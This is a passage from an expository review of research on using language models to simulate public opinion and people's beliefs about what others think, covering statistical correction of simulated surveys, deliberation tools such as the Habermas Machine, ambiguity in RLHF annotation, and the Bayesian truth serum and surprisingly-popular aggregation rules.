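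The calculation covers only errors that average out to zero. A constant bias carries over in full to the gap. If a model gives the same figure for p and s, its two errors may correlate strongly, yet it predicts a gap of zero everywhere. Some of the digital twins' biases could shrink the gap in this way. The twins tended to show perfect knowledge where people made mistakes, and they were more likely than people to say that others are fair and can be trusted. A simulated respondent with both tendencies could estimate support for climate action more accurately than real people do, so the simulation would not reproduce the public's error.

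#### Compression

If a model halves the differences between groups, as the models roughly did for norms across 90 societies, it underestimates large gaps and overestimates small ones. Suppose two regions have true gaps of 40 and 10 points. The model would predict gaps of 32.5 and 17.5, each halfway between the true gap and the average of 25. A campaign that used these predictions to target regions with gaps above 35 points would miss the first region.

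A campaign that picks the region with the largest predicted gap would still choose correctly, as long as other errors don't change the order. If the researcher knows the model halves real differences, they can double the predicted gaps to recover the real gaps of 40 and 10. But this also doubles any random error, so it would not have helped with the norms.

Compression in s alone can instead exaggerate the difference between populations' gaps. Suppose that support is 80% in one region and 50% in another, and residents guess 50% and 30%, so the gaps are 30 and 20 points. If the researcher has the correct p from a poll but the model halves the difference in s, it predicts guesses of 45% and 35%. The gaps become 35 and 15 points, so they differ by 20 points rather than 10. A researcher therefore needs to find out which prediction the model compresses before trying to correct the gap.

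#### A correct average with the wrong explanation

Excessive consistency can leave the group's average guess unchanged while distorting how far off each subgroup is. Suppose 69% of people support a policy, supporters guess on average that 48% do, and everyone else guesses 34%. The overall average guess is about 44%. A model that exaggerates projection might have supporters guess 58% and everyone else 12%, which also averages about 44%.

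The real and simulated surveys show the same perception gap but lead to different practical conclusions. On average, real supporters think they are in the minority, which might keep them quiet, while simulated supporters think they are in the majority. A campaign that relied on the simulation might therefore address only opponents.

Too little variety in simulated guesses causes a similar problem. If people's guesses about how much of the public agrees average 43%, with a standard deviation of 24 points, and follow a bell curve, about 39% of people guess 50% or more. If the simulated guesses have the same average but half the standard deviation, only about 28% of them are 50% or more, so the simulation understates how many people believe that at least half of the public agrees.

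### Fine-tuning on survey data

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a specific kind of data. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of groups paired with the distribution of each group's answers, a pairing that is rare in ordinary text. This reduced the Wasserstein distance between the models' predictions and people's answers by 32 to 46% compared with the best other methods.

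The improvement may not carry over to other kinds of questions. *MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang) tested three of these fine-tuned models on social media polls from Reddit and Weibo, on topics such as games, travel and technology. On a score where 1 is perfect and predicting an even split among the answers gets 0.70, the fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B got 0.805, while the ordinary chatbot version got 0.844. The other two fine-tuned models also did worse than their chatbot counterparts.

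Mao and colleagues attribute this to training on surveys without social context. But the comparison was between fine-tuned base models and chatbots, and the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and a structured reply, which chatbots are trained to give. Some of the difference could therefore come from the prompt format. Testing the fine-tuned models in the format they were trained on would help separate the two explanations.

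Fine-tuning on opinion polls could make predictions of second-order beliefs worse. Polls teach a model what groups think, and a model whose predictions are already too close to a group's actual opinions may move closer still. To learn how people misjudge others' opinions, it would need many surveys that also ask people what they think others think.

An easier option is to put a few survey results in the prompt. Meister and colleagues gave five models the same group's answers to the five most similar questions, which improved the predictions of four. For second-order beliefs, the equivalent would be to show a model the group's average guesses on similar issues.

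### Correcting a model with a small survey

Another approach uses real people's answers to measure the model's error and then subtracts it. Statisticians have long combined surveys with predictions in this way. Angelopoulos and colleagues adapted the idea to machine learning in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) calls the correction "rectification".

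Suppose a researcher asks 100 randomly chosen people to guess what percentage of others support a policy, and has a model simulate each person's guess. The real guesses average 43% and the simulated ones 52%, so the model is 9 points too high. The model then simulates 10,000 more people from the same population, whose guesses average 50%. Subtracting 9 points gives a corrected estimate of 41%.

The correction removes the model's average bias, however large, if the 100 people are a fair sample. It makes the estimate more precise than the 100 real guesses alone only if the model can predict who will guess high and who will guess low. With the best weighting of the model's predictions, *n* real answers give an estimate as precise as *n*/(1 − *r*²) real answers would alone, where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated answers. At the digital twins' average correlation of 0.20, 100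 answers are equivalent to only 104. At 0.5 they would be equivalent to 133, and at 0.8 to 278.

When a model predicts poorly, nearly all the information in the estimate comes from the real survey, and giving the predictions full weight can make the estimate slightly less precise. For example, if simulated answers have a correlation of 0.20 with real ones and vary half as much, the variance is about 5% higher than that of the survey alone.

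The correction also applies only to the population surveyed. A national correction of 9 points could hide an error of 15 points among rural residents and 3 among city residents. Correcting each group separately requires real answers from each group, which reduces the savings.

Researchers therefore have to decide where to use a limited number of real answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies how to divide them between questions before the survey begins. A standard rule from survey sampling is to assign answers in proportion to the standard deviation of the model's errors on each question. If the standard deviation is 30 points on one question and 10 on another, 400 answers should be split 300 to 100. This reduces the combined variance of the two estimates by a fifth compared with an equal split. But researchers have to predict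 the standard deviations before seeing any answers.

Fine-tuning and correction also need the same data. A model usually fits the answers it was trained on better than new ones, so measuring its error on those answers gives too low an estimate. Holding out some answers avoids this but leaves fewer for training.

### Honest intervals

A confidence interval is well calibrated if it contains the true value as often as its stated confidence level implies. Simulated surveys easily produce intervals that are too narrow, because a model can generate as many answers as the researcher likes. With 10,000 simulated answers to a yes-or-no question, the usual 95% interval extends only about 1 point either side of the estimate. If the model's estimate is 8 points off, the interval excludes the true value, and generating more answers narrows the interval without correcting the error.

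*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) avoids overly narrow confidence intervals by limiting the number of simulated answers. In one example, an interval from 150 answers extends 8 percentage points either side of the estimate and contains the truth only about half the time. An interval from 50 answers extends 14 points either side and contains the truth about 80% of the time. Researchers can choose the number of answers by testing the model on similar questions that people have already answered, and finding the number that gives intervals containing the truth about 95% of the time. That number is also roughly how many real respondents the model is worth for such questions.

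The method depends on the earlier questions being similar to the new one. Intervals that work for people's own opinions could fail for second-order beliefs, where a model may also mistakenly report what others actually believe instead of what the public guesses they believe. Surveys that ask about both are much rarer than ordinary polls, so researchers have less data for checking the intervals.

### Repairs tried on second-order beliefs

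To improve predictions of second-order beliefs, researchers have mainly tried changing the prompt. Kang and colleagues used life stories, Deng and colleagues used three-stage prompts, and Powdthavee and Geiger supplied background facts about each country. All three approaches had mixed results, and none of the prompts included people's actual guesses about what others believe.

The evidence for fine-tuning, statistical correction and valid intervals comes mainly from predicting people's own answers. The 125-country survey could provide a first test of statistical correction for second-order beliefs. GPT-4o mini's predictions were about 13 points too high on average, so a researcher could measure this bias in 20 randomly chosen countries and subtract it in the other 105. If the errors scatter around the bias with a standard deviation of 8 points, 20 countries would give an estimate of the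 bias to within about 2 points. Subtracting the bias would not reduce the scatter, so the corrected model would still need to be more accurate than a single guess fitted to the same 20 countries and used for all the others.

A small survey in every country might be even better. If guesses vary everywhere as much as they did in the American carbon-tax survey, the average guess of 17 randomly chosen people would typically be off by 4.6 points, which is also the average error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best model in the 125-country test. Reaching 17 people who fairly represent a country is harder than it sounds, but a pollster already interviewing hundreds of people there would only need to add the question.

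## Correcting misperceptions in public deliberation

Once researchers know what a group thinks and what its members believe it thinks, they can tell the members about the difference. Public deliberation, in which citizens discuss an issue before a decision, is an obvious place to do this because what people say depends partly on what they expect the others to think.

### Silence, compromise and expected hostility

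People who believe they are in the minority often keep quiet. Their silence makes their view look rarer, which gives others who share it a reason to keep quiet too. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this a spiral of silence. Mistaken beliefs about opponents can also discourage compromise. A Democrat who thinks most Republicans would ignore court rulings may see little point in bargaining with them, and may excuse the same behaviour in Democrats.

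Some people avoid the discussion altogether. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked 608 American partisans to choose between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and thinking about their own death. They varied the time spent thinking about death until a participant found the two options equally unpleasant. That time averaged 9.65 minutes when the conversation partner was a person and 5.06 minutes when it was a chatbot. They cite earlier research showing that people overestimate how unpleasant it is to hear opposing views.

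A deliberation tool could help in three ways. It could find the issues on which group members misjudge one another's opinions, tell participants the true distribution of opinion, or propose a statement that more people would accept than participants expect. Most of the evidence is about the second, and most of the experiments that tested it did not involve a language model.

### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

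*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports the best-known success in correcting misperceptions. The researchers invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh to sessions of 30 men from the same area, where the average participant knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

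Half of the men then learned the true number for their session. Finally, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who weren't told the number, 23% chose the service. Learning it raised this rate by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. Their sign-up rate rose from 21% to about a third, a 57% increase.

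Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again. Wives of men who had received the information were 10 percentage points more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (from 6%) and 5 percentage points more likely to have had an interview (from 1%). The sample was too small to show whether more of them had found work. The men who had received the information still believed that more of their neighbours supported women working.

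In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job that they could do from home or, for 20% more pay, in a shopping mall. Some first read that 82% of young married Saudi men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Reading this raised the share who chose the mall from 18% to about 33%.

The correction probably worked so well because most of the men already held the view and only needed to learn that acting on it was acceptable. They also had an easy way to act on it within minutes. In a separate survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives, and their misperceptions were by far the largest, while men who often discussed it had very small ones. This fits the spiral of silence, although men who knew their friends' views may also have found the subject easier to raise.

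### Climate messages

Climate action looks like a similar case, since most people support it but underestimate how many others do. In some experiments, telling people what others think changed their opinions. According to *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Americans who read that most Americans are angry about inaction became more supportive of climate policy. But many such experiments used invented figures, which can exaggerate public agreement and so inflate the effect of the message.

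In that study, participants in 11 countries therefore learned the real share of their compatriots who believe in human-caused climate change. This had almost no effect on believers' willingness to change their lifestyle or their support for government action. Their willingness to express their opinion, the outcome that matters most for deliberation, rose by about 0.05 standard deviations. The plausible range runs from −0.02 to 0.11, so the message may have had no effect on it.

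Correcting people's beliefs about public opinion can have a lasting effect on those beliefs without changing people's own views. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* describes an experiment by Barnfield and colleagues, who surveyed 2,801 people in Germany twice, about two weeks apart. People who had underestimated support for climate action raised their estimates after seeing the true figures, and the change was still visible two weeks later. Their own beliefs, policy preferences and intentions stayed the same. At first they also thought climate policies were slightly more feasible, but this effect had disappeared by the second survey.

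It isn't always clear which figure would correct a misperception. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports on surveys by Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37% said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did so when given the chance. Participants guessed that 34% would say they would donate, which was nearly right, and that 23% would actually donate, which was far too high.

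In two further surveys, the researchers told some people that 68% of participants were willing to donate and others that 4% had donated. The 68% message raised stated willingness to donate, but neither message clearly affected actual donations. A tool that reported only the 68% would be accurate, but participants could take it as a promise that others will donate. The 4% is more useful to a group deciding whether to rely on voluntary donations.

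### Showing partisans each other's views

Correcting what partisans believe about the other party also requires overcoming distrust. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, Markant and colleagues (2025) asked 483 American partisans to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly a typical member of the other party supported four kinds of political violence and six undemocratic practices. Democrats overestimated support for violence by about 41 points and for undemocratic practices by about 46, while Republicans overestimated them by about 25 and 32.

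Participants then saw charts of their guesses. In three of the four groups, the charts also showed the other party's average answer. One of these three groups also saw a bar covering 75% of the answers, and another saw a dot for every person's answer. Afterwards, all participants rated their own support for the same ten actions. The table shows the difference in support between each of the three groups and the group that saw only its own guesses.

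| What the chart added | Own support for violence (points) | Own support for undemocratic practices (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| Average and bar | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Average and dots | −4.3 | −5.7 |

These estimates come from a planned statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between questions. A simpler test found no overall difference between the groups, and its only significant effect was from the dots, for undemocratic practices. The evidence that corrections worked is therefore modest, and the study did not follow up with participants.

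The bar may have done worst because it began at zero and could stretch far to the right, making a few people's extreme answers look like a common position. Dots show that extreme members exist but are rare. Any tool that summarises opinion could similarly mislead people by giving only a percentage or range, even an accurate one.

Even after the correction, participants remembered the other party's average support for violence as about 17 points higher than the chart had shown. Those whose guesses had been furthest off also trusted the data least. They had some reason to be cautious, since the figures came from a survey of 218 Democrats and 174 Republicans in June 2022, nearly three years before participants saw them.

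Corrections have also had limited effects in other research on partisans. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that a correction had no effect when participants also saw a challenge to it or a conflicting account, as they would in most real debates. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and found the evidence weak. In its own experiments with 2,846 people, corrections changed participants' beliefs about the other party but had no consistent effect on animosity or on support for violence and undemocratic practices.

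Effects on feelings also fade quickly. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) describes an analysis of many treatments, including corrections and conversations with opponents. The treatments improved feelings towards the other party by 5.3% on average, but three-quarters of the gain had disappeared after a week and nearly all of it after two.

### Talking to a bot from the other party

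Talking with a simulated partisan might also correct people's misperceptions of the other party. In a July 2026 study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, partisans spent ten minutes questioning GPT-4o about environmental policy while it played a typical member of the other party. Democrats began much worse informed about Republicans than Republicans were about Democrats, and GPT-4o's simulated Democrat and Republican were both too extreme.

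Participants' estimates of the other party's answers became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. The improvement was much larger for Democrats (0.71 standard deviations) than for Republicans (0.22). Warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and people whose estimates improved more also warmed more. This experiment had no control group, so some of the gain in accuracy could have come from answering the same questions twice.

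The other experiments compared the bot with a chatbot that debated whether cats or dogs are better. Democrats who had talked with the simulated Republican rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 after the pet debate. In another experiment, 1,069 partisans who had chatted for five minutes could choose between a real conversation with someone from the other party and three minutes of thinking about death. Of those who had debated pets, 61% chose the conversation, compared with 67% of those who had talked with the partisan bot. The increase is small, but it matters for deliberation because people have to take part before they can learn from each other.

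In a sample of 1,104 Democrats, the effect on warmth fell from 0.46 standard deviations after the chat to 0.05 a week later, and the remaining 0.05 could be due to chance. In a rank-based analysis, about a fifth of the effect remained.

Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that a guide doesn't have to be accurate, "only less wrong than the learner". This explains the result for Democrats, whose average error was more than twice the bot's. It doesn't explain why Republicans became more accurate, because the simulated Democrat was further from the truth than the average Republican guess. One possible reason is that individual guesses vary widely, so many Republicans were further off than the average and could still learn from a flawed bot. The bot may also have been more moderate in conversation than on the questionnaire. Its score came from its answer probabilities, which can be less accurate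 than a model's written answers.

### What the Habermas Machine predicts

The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, takes the third approach and writes statements that a group can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without members ever talking to each other directly.

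Each member first writes a short paragraph giving an opinion. One language model then drafts many group statements. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each member's paragraph to predict how much that member would agree with each draft, which gives a predicted ranking for each member. The system then holds a simulated election with the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs by how many members are predicted to prefer each, and can find a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it by the same process.

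In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a popular statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Members' positions on the issue also moved closer together after machine-mediated discussion, but not when people only exchanged opinions.

All of these predictions are about first-order preferences. The reward model estimates whether Anna would like a statement, given what she wrote, but not how many of the others she thinks would like it.

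| Draft statement | Members who would accept it | Members' average guess of that number |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians should listen to young people | 5 | 5 |
| Lower the voting age to 16 for local elections only | 4 | 2 |
| Lower the voting age to 16 for all elections | 2 | 3 |

A tool that selected for the widest acceptance would choose the first statement, but members would learn nothing new from it. The second would correct a misperception, since twice as many people accept it as the group expects. A tool needs the last column to find the second statement, and that column can't be worked out from each member's own preferences.

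The machine might still correct misperceptions as a side effect. A member who sees the winning statement may realise that the others' views are closer to their own than they expected, which could be part of why positions converged. But persuasive statements could produce the same convergence. The main results concern people's ratings of the statements and their own positions on the issue, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Asking members before and after deliberation how many of the others agree with them would distinguish between them.

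### What has followed it

Later tools have mostly tried to involve more people or improve the discussion. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, and then combining the statements in two more rounds. They warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements like the first one in the invented example. They also report that the original reward model, which was small, dated and trained on participants' rankings, predicted better than a large general-purpose model. A model that predicts second-order beliefs might likewise need training on people's guesses about their own group.

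*Habermolt* (2026) gives each user an AI representative that writes and ranks statements on their behalf, so that they don't have to keep reading, writing and coming back as a discussion develops. These rankings are again first-order preferences. Delegation saves users time, but they also lose a chance to find out what the others think.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) imitated the Habermas Machine with a small general-purpose model and found no clear improvement from raising the number of draft statements from 1 to 50. However, language models, not people, scored the statements, and the imitation lacked the Habermas Machine's specially trained reward model.

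Other tools support live discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Revel had some of 1,173 Americans think through their position with a chatbot before discussing it in groups of three. This improved the quality of the discussion by 0.31 standard deviations compared with no reflection. Participants also reported more empathy for people who disagreed and a better understanding of their reasoning, but these self-reports don't measure whether they could guess others' views correctly. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), where groups divided money between charities, AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, although participants preferred having them.

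No published deliberation tool appears to predict second-order beliefs or routinely measure them. Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements, resembles the correction experiments because it shows users where opinion is divided and where it isn't, but it doesn't collect their expectations about what others think. Powdthavee and Geiger's models predict such expectations for whole countries, but not for the members of a discussion group.

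A group that is already meeting doesn't need predictions. An anonymous vote, a guess about the vote, and the true count are enough, and the Saudi sessions included all three. An organiser could repeat this with a short form before any discussion to learn which issues most need a correction.

### If the tool gets the consensus wrong

People may be tempted to rely on predictions when the group being described is absent, such as the rest of the country or supporters of another party. A tool that overstates agreement could then create the misperception it was meant to correct. Dissenters who are told that nearly everyone disagrees with them may stop speaking up, which would make the false figure look right.

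*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* gave AI agents the initial answers of people from 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups ended in full agreement, depending on the counting method. In like-for-like comparisons, the rate among simulated groups was 34 to 44 percentage points higher. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did, so the simulation didn't reproduce the silence that a deliberation tool is supposed to address. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the models couldn't recall its solution, agents that reasoned before answering agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

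A tool that predicts how others would react to an unpopular opinion could also make participants too cautious about voicing it, because models tend to overpredict how harshly people punish those who break norms.

Some critics object even to an accurate consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that deliberation, as Habermas understood it, should not be steered towards consensus as its goal. On this view, a well-chosen statement that everyone accepts could still end an argument that people needed to have. Showing the whole distribution of opinion, including minority views, avoids some of this problem.

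People's unaided guesses may be less accurate than a tool's estimates, as they were for Democrats in the bot study. How often this is true depends on individual guesses as well as the group's average. Suppose guesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24 points, as in the American carbon-tax survey, and a tool's estimate is 10 points too high.

| Group's average guess | Average person's error without the tool | People whose guess was closer than the tool's figure |
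|---|---|---|
| 26 points too low | 29 points | 19% |
| 7.5 points too low | 20 points | 31% |

In both groups, the average person would be more accurate if they believed the tool. But in the second group, the average guess would go from 7.5 points too low to 10 points too high, because the tool gives everyone the same error, while people's own errors partly cancel out. It also matters whether the error makes a minority view look like the majority view. A 10-point overestimate does this if true support is 45%, but not if it is 69%.

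Participants can catch only some of these errors. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people the reward model's predictions so that they can correct them. This would work well for predictions about their own views, since they know whether they like a statement. But they can't check a prediction that 70% of the country likes it, and anyone who misjudges the country may "correct" a figure that was right.

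An experiment could test whether such a tool helps. Participants would first give their own view and guess how many people in a given population share it. The researchers would then randomly assign them to see nothing, a model's prediction or the result of a new poll, and have them guess again before a discussion and two weeks later. The tool would have helped if people who saw the prediction guessed closer to the poll result than people who saw nothing. The researchers should also report how many people's guesses the prediction made less accurate, and whether people in the minority spoke less in the discussion. Comparing the prediction group with the poll group would show how much more a poll improves guesses, which would help an organiser decide whether to pay for one instead.

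## Training AI on aggregate preferences

A deliberation tool that misjudges public opinion misleads the people in one discussion, but the same misjudgment trained into a chatbot can affect everyone who uses the chatbot. Developers train chatbots on many human judgments about which answers are good, and those judgments can contain second-order beliefs even when nobody set out to collect them.

### How preferences reach a model

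The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid annotators compare several answers to the same prompt and say which is better or less harmful. The developer combines their judgments, often by majority vote, and trains a reward model to predict how annotators would judge other answers. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The chatbot therefore learns whatever the annotators reported, whether that was their own preference or a guess about someone else's.

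A language model can also do the judging, which is much cheaper. In Constitutional AI, a model compares answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic's staff put together the original list for its chatbot, but in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) let members of the public choose the principles. As *C3AI* (2025) describes the process, the public submitted guidelines for AI behaviour through a voting system. The researchers selected guidelines based on the public's votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and fine-tuned a model on the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's list. But the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose apply to everyone.

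Other public-input projects, such as Global Dialogues, help developers test models. The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, which asks people from over 70 countries about AI every two months. Agnew, the organisation's research director, describes using the answers to check how well models predict what particular demographic groups will say. The results Agnew reports are all first-order beliefs. For example, nearly one in five people find a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable, and more than one in ten would consider one themselves. If the surveys also asked people how many others they think find such relationships acceptable, developers could test models' predictions of second-order beliefs in the same countries.

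### When annotators answer for other people

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment to new cases, providing evidence about facts or public opinion, and deciding as representatives of the public. In the first role, annotators have to guess what the designers would say, which is a second-order belief about a company. OpenAI's researchers used annotators this way for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. They wrote that they were training it on their own preferences, and they counted less than 75% agreement with the researchers against applicants for the annotation work.

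If the developer wants to know what the public thinks, the wording of the question matters. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) asked, "How toxic do you personally find this comment?" The answers measure p. Answers to one of Coyne's examples, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", are guesses about others, so they reflect s. An instruction such as "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" can be read either way. Coyne expects vague instructions to produce a mix of answers to different questions, and suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

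Suppose that 70% of a group would accept a chatbot's frank answer to a medical question, but its members guess on average that only 45% would. The developer wants the chatbot to give the answer if most people would accept it and to refuse otherwise. If the guesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24 points, as in the American carbon-tax survey, about 42% of annotators from this group will guess that a majority would accept the answer.

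| How annotators read the question | Annotators who say yes | What the chatbot learns by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All: "Would you accept this answer?" | 70% | To answer |
| All: "Would most people accept it?" | 42% | To refuse |
| Half read it each way | 56% | To answer |
| Four-fifths read it as about most people | 47% | To refuse |

With the second reading, the developer trains the model to refuse when 70% of the group do not want it to. The annotators have answered honestly and followed the instructions, so the developer can't detect the error from the ratings. Using percentages instead of a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. If 60% would accept a blander answer, and people guess this correctly, the frank answer scores higher than the blander one on people's own views (70% to 60%) but lower on their guesses about others (45% to 60%).

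Checking annotators for consistency won't catch this error either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing rating data, which reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. But this filter would keep someone who consistently answers on behalf of "most people". The paper makes a similar point about the word "helpful", which one annotator may consistently take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive.

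Annotators may also try to influence the model, in which case their answers measure neither p nor s. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier research in which annotators who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted.

### Comparing people's ratings with their guesses

In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) had 274 American women and 272 American men rate the toxicity of 120 online comments, half of them attacking women and half attacking men. Another 258 people then guessed what percentage of women or men would rate each comment as toxic.

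Guesses about a group's opinion varied less than the individual ratings but were more biased. When both cost the same, people's own ratings usually gave the better estimate. Guesses from outsiders could do better when members of the group were expensive to recruit and the budget was small, especially if each person guessed for women and men side by side. The best estimates on a limited budget combined many cheap guesses with a few ratings from the group itself, which the researchers used to correct the guesses. Researchers can correct a simulated survey with a small real one on the same principle.

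*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) added answers from 97 non-binary people to these data and found that people underestimated how many members of a group would find a comment toxic. A chatbot trained on these guesses would be too permissive, the opposite of the unwanted refusal in the medical example. Developers therefore can't assume that training on guesses about others makes a model more cautious.

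Annotators who give their own views can also misrepresent a group they don't belong to. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

#### What model judges report

Amin and colleagues also asked language models what percentage of each group would find a comment toxic. The three GPT models in their main comparison came closer to the true share than a single human guesser did. Some models overestimated the share, possibly because their safety training had made them cautious. One model estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. This is a low standard. If half of all women find a comment toxic, the average of three to five ratings will typically be 22 to 29 percentage points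 off.

The models' errors grew as groups became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. People did better than most of the models at telling which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Models sometimes gave worse estimates when they reasoned before answering, because they began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would call the comment toxic.

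These results suggest that a model judge doesn't necessarily repeat people's mistakes about each other. If a developer wants p, a model asked for p may be a better source than a person asked to guess it. But a model judge could confuse a group's opinion with what others think that opinion is, as some simulated partisans seemed to do. Coyne notes that when a model applies a principle, its judgment may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or a mixture of the two.

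This uncertainty remains even if the public votes on the principles. Participants who voted for a principle such as "Choose the response that most people would find acceptable" would be giving their own views, but the model applying it would still have to estimate what most people find acceptable. A developer could test the model by asking it, in separate prompts, how many people find a comment toxic and what people would estimate that number to be. Duan and colleagues' data contain the answers to both questions, but Amin and colleagues asked the models only the first.

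### The Bayesian truth serum

Some methods collect second-order beliefs deliberately. In 2004, the MIT researcher Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Each person answers a question and predicts what percentage of others will give each answer. The prediction earns more the closer it is to the actual percentages, and the answer itself receives this score:

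score = log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, so very low predictions lower it more than they would lower an ordinary average. An answer scores above zero when people underestimate how common it is. If the mean predictions in the medical example are 45% for accepting the answer and 55% for rejecting it, accepting scores log(70/45), or 0.44, and rejecting scores log(30/55), or −0.61.

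This rewards honesty because people's own views affect what they expect of others. Suppose people know only their own answer and reason as Dawes recommends. A supporter expects 67% of people to say yes. They also expect supporters to predict 67% and opponents to predict 33%, for an average prediction of about 56%. So a supporter expects yes to be more common than predicted (67% against 56%) and no to be less common (33% against 44%). An opponent expects the reverse. In a large group, each person does best by answering truthfully as long as the others do too.

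The method therefore depends on social projection, as does the model in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017).

A developer could pay annotators this way to discourage them from copying what they think the majority or the company wants. Annotators would report what they think others believe separately, so they would have less reason to let it influence their own ratings.

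### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two responses, each person's own answer and their prediction of how others will answer, to find the correct answer. Their rule chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted. If 60% of people say yes to a question but on average they predict that 75% will, then no gets 40% instead of the predicted 25%, and the rule chooses no even though most people said yes.

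Prelec and colleagues give the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because they know it is a large, historic city. They expect almost everyone to agree, while those who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be in the minority.

Prelec and colleagues explain why the rule works by imagining two possible worlds. In the real one, Philadelphia is not the capital, but 60% of people say it is. In the other, it is the capital, and 90% say so. If people know these percentages but not which world they live in, their predictions of the vote will fall between 60% and 90%. The actual vote of 60% is lower than the average prediction, so the correct answer is no.

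Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, partly because most predictions about general knowledge were close to an even split and so rarely changed the result. Art professionals and laypeople also estimated the prices of artworks. Majorities seldom recognised expensive works, because everyone knows that most art is cheap and majority voting counts this shared knowledge once for each voter. Under the rule, a work needed only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to be valued at over $30,000.

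#### If a model supplies the prediction

Asking every respondent for a prediction takes time, so a developer might ask a language model instead. In the example with 60% yes votes, a model that predicted 55% rather than 75% would reverse the result, because yes would be more popular than predicted. The rule uses only the sign of the perception gap, so an error in the model's prediction changes the result only if it moves the prediction across 60%, for example from 61% to 59%.

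In the 125-country test, GPT-4o mini's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's predictions of s were too close to p. A model that made this mistake here might predict 67.5%, halfway between s (75%) and p (60%). The rule would still give "no" as the answer, but with half the margin for other errors. If those errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of reversing the result rises from about 0.1% to about 7%. If a model repeated p, it would predict 60%, and the rule could not give an answer.

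Researchers have tried several related methods with language models, but these trials don't show whether a model can supply people's predictions for this rule. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) comes closest. Its method rewards people for informative written evaluations and uses a language model to estimate how different people's evaluations are related, so nobody has to predict what others will write. The method assumes that the model's estimates are good.

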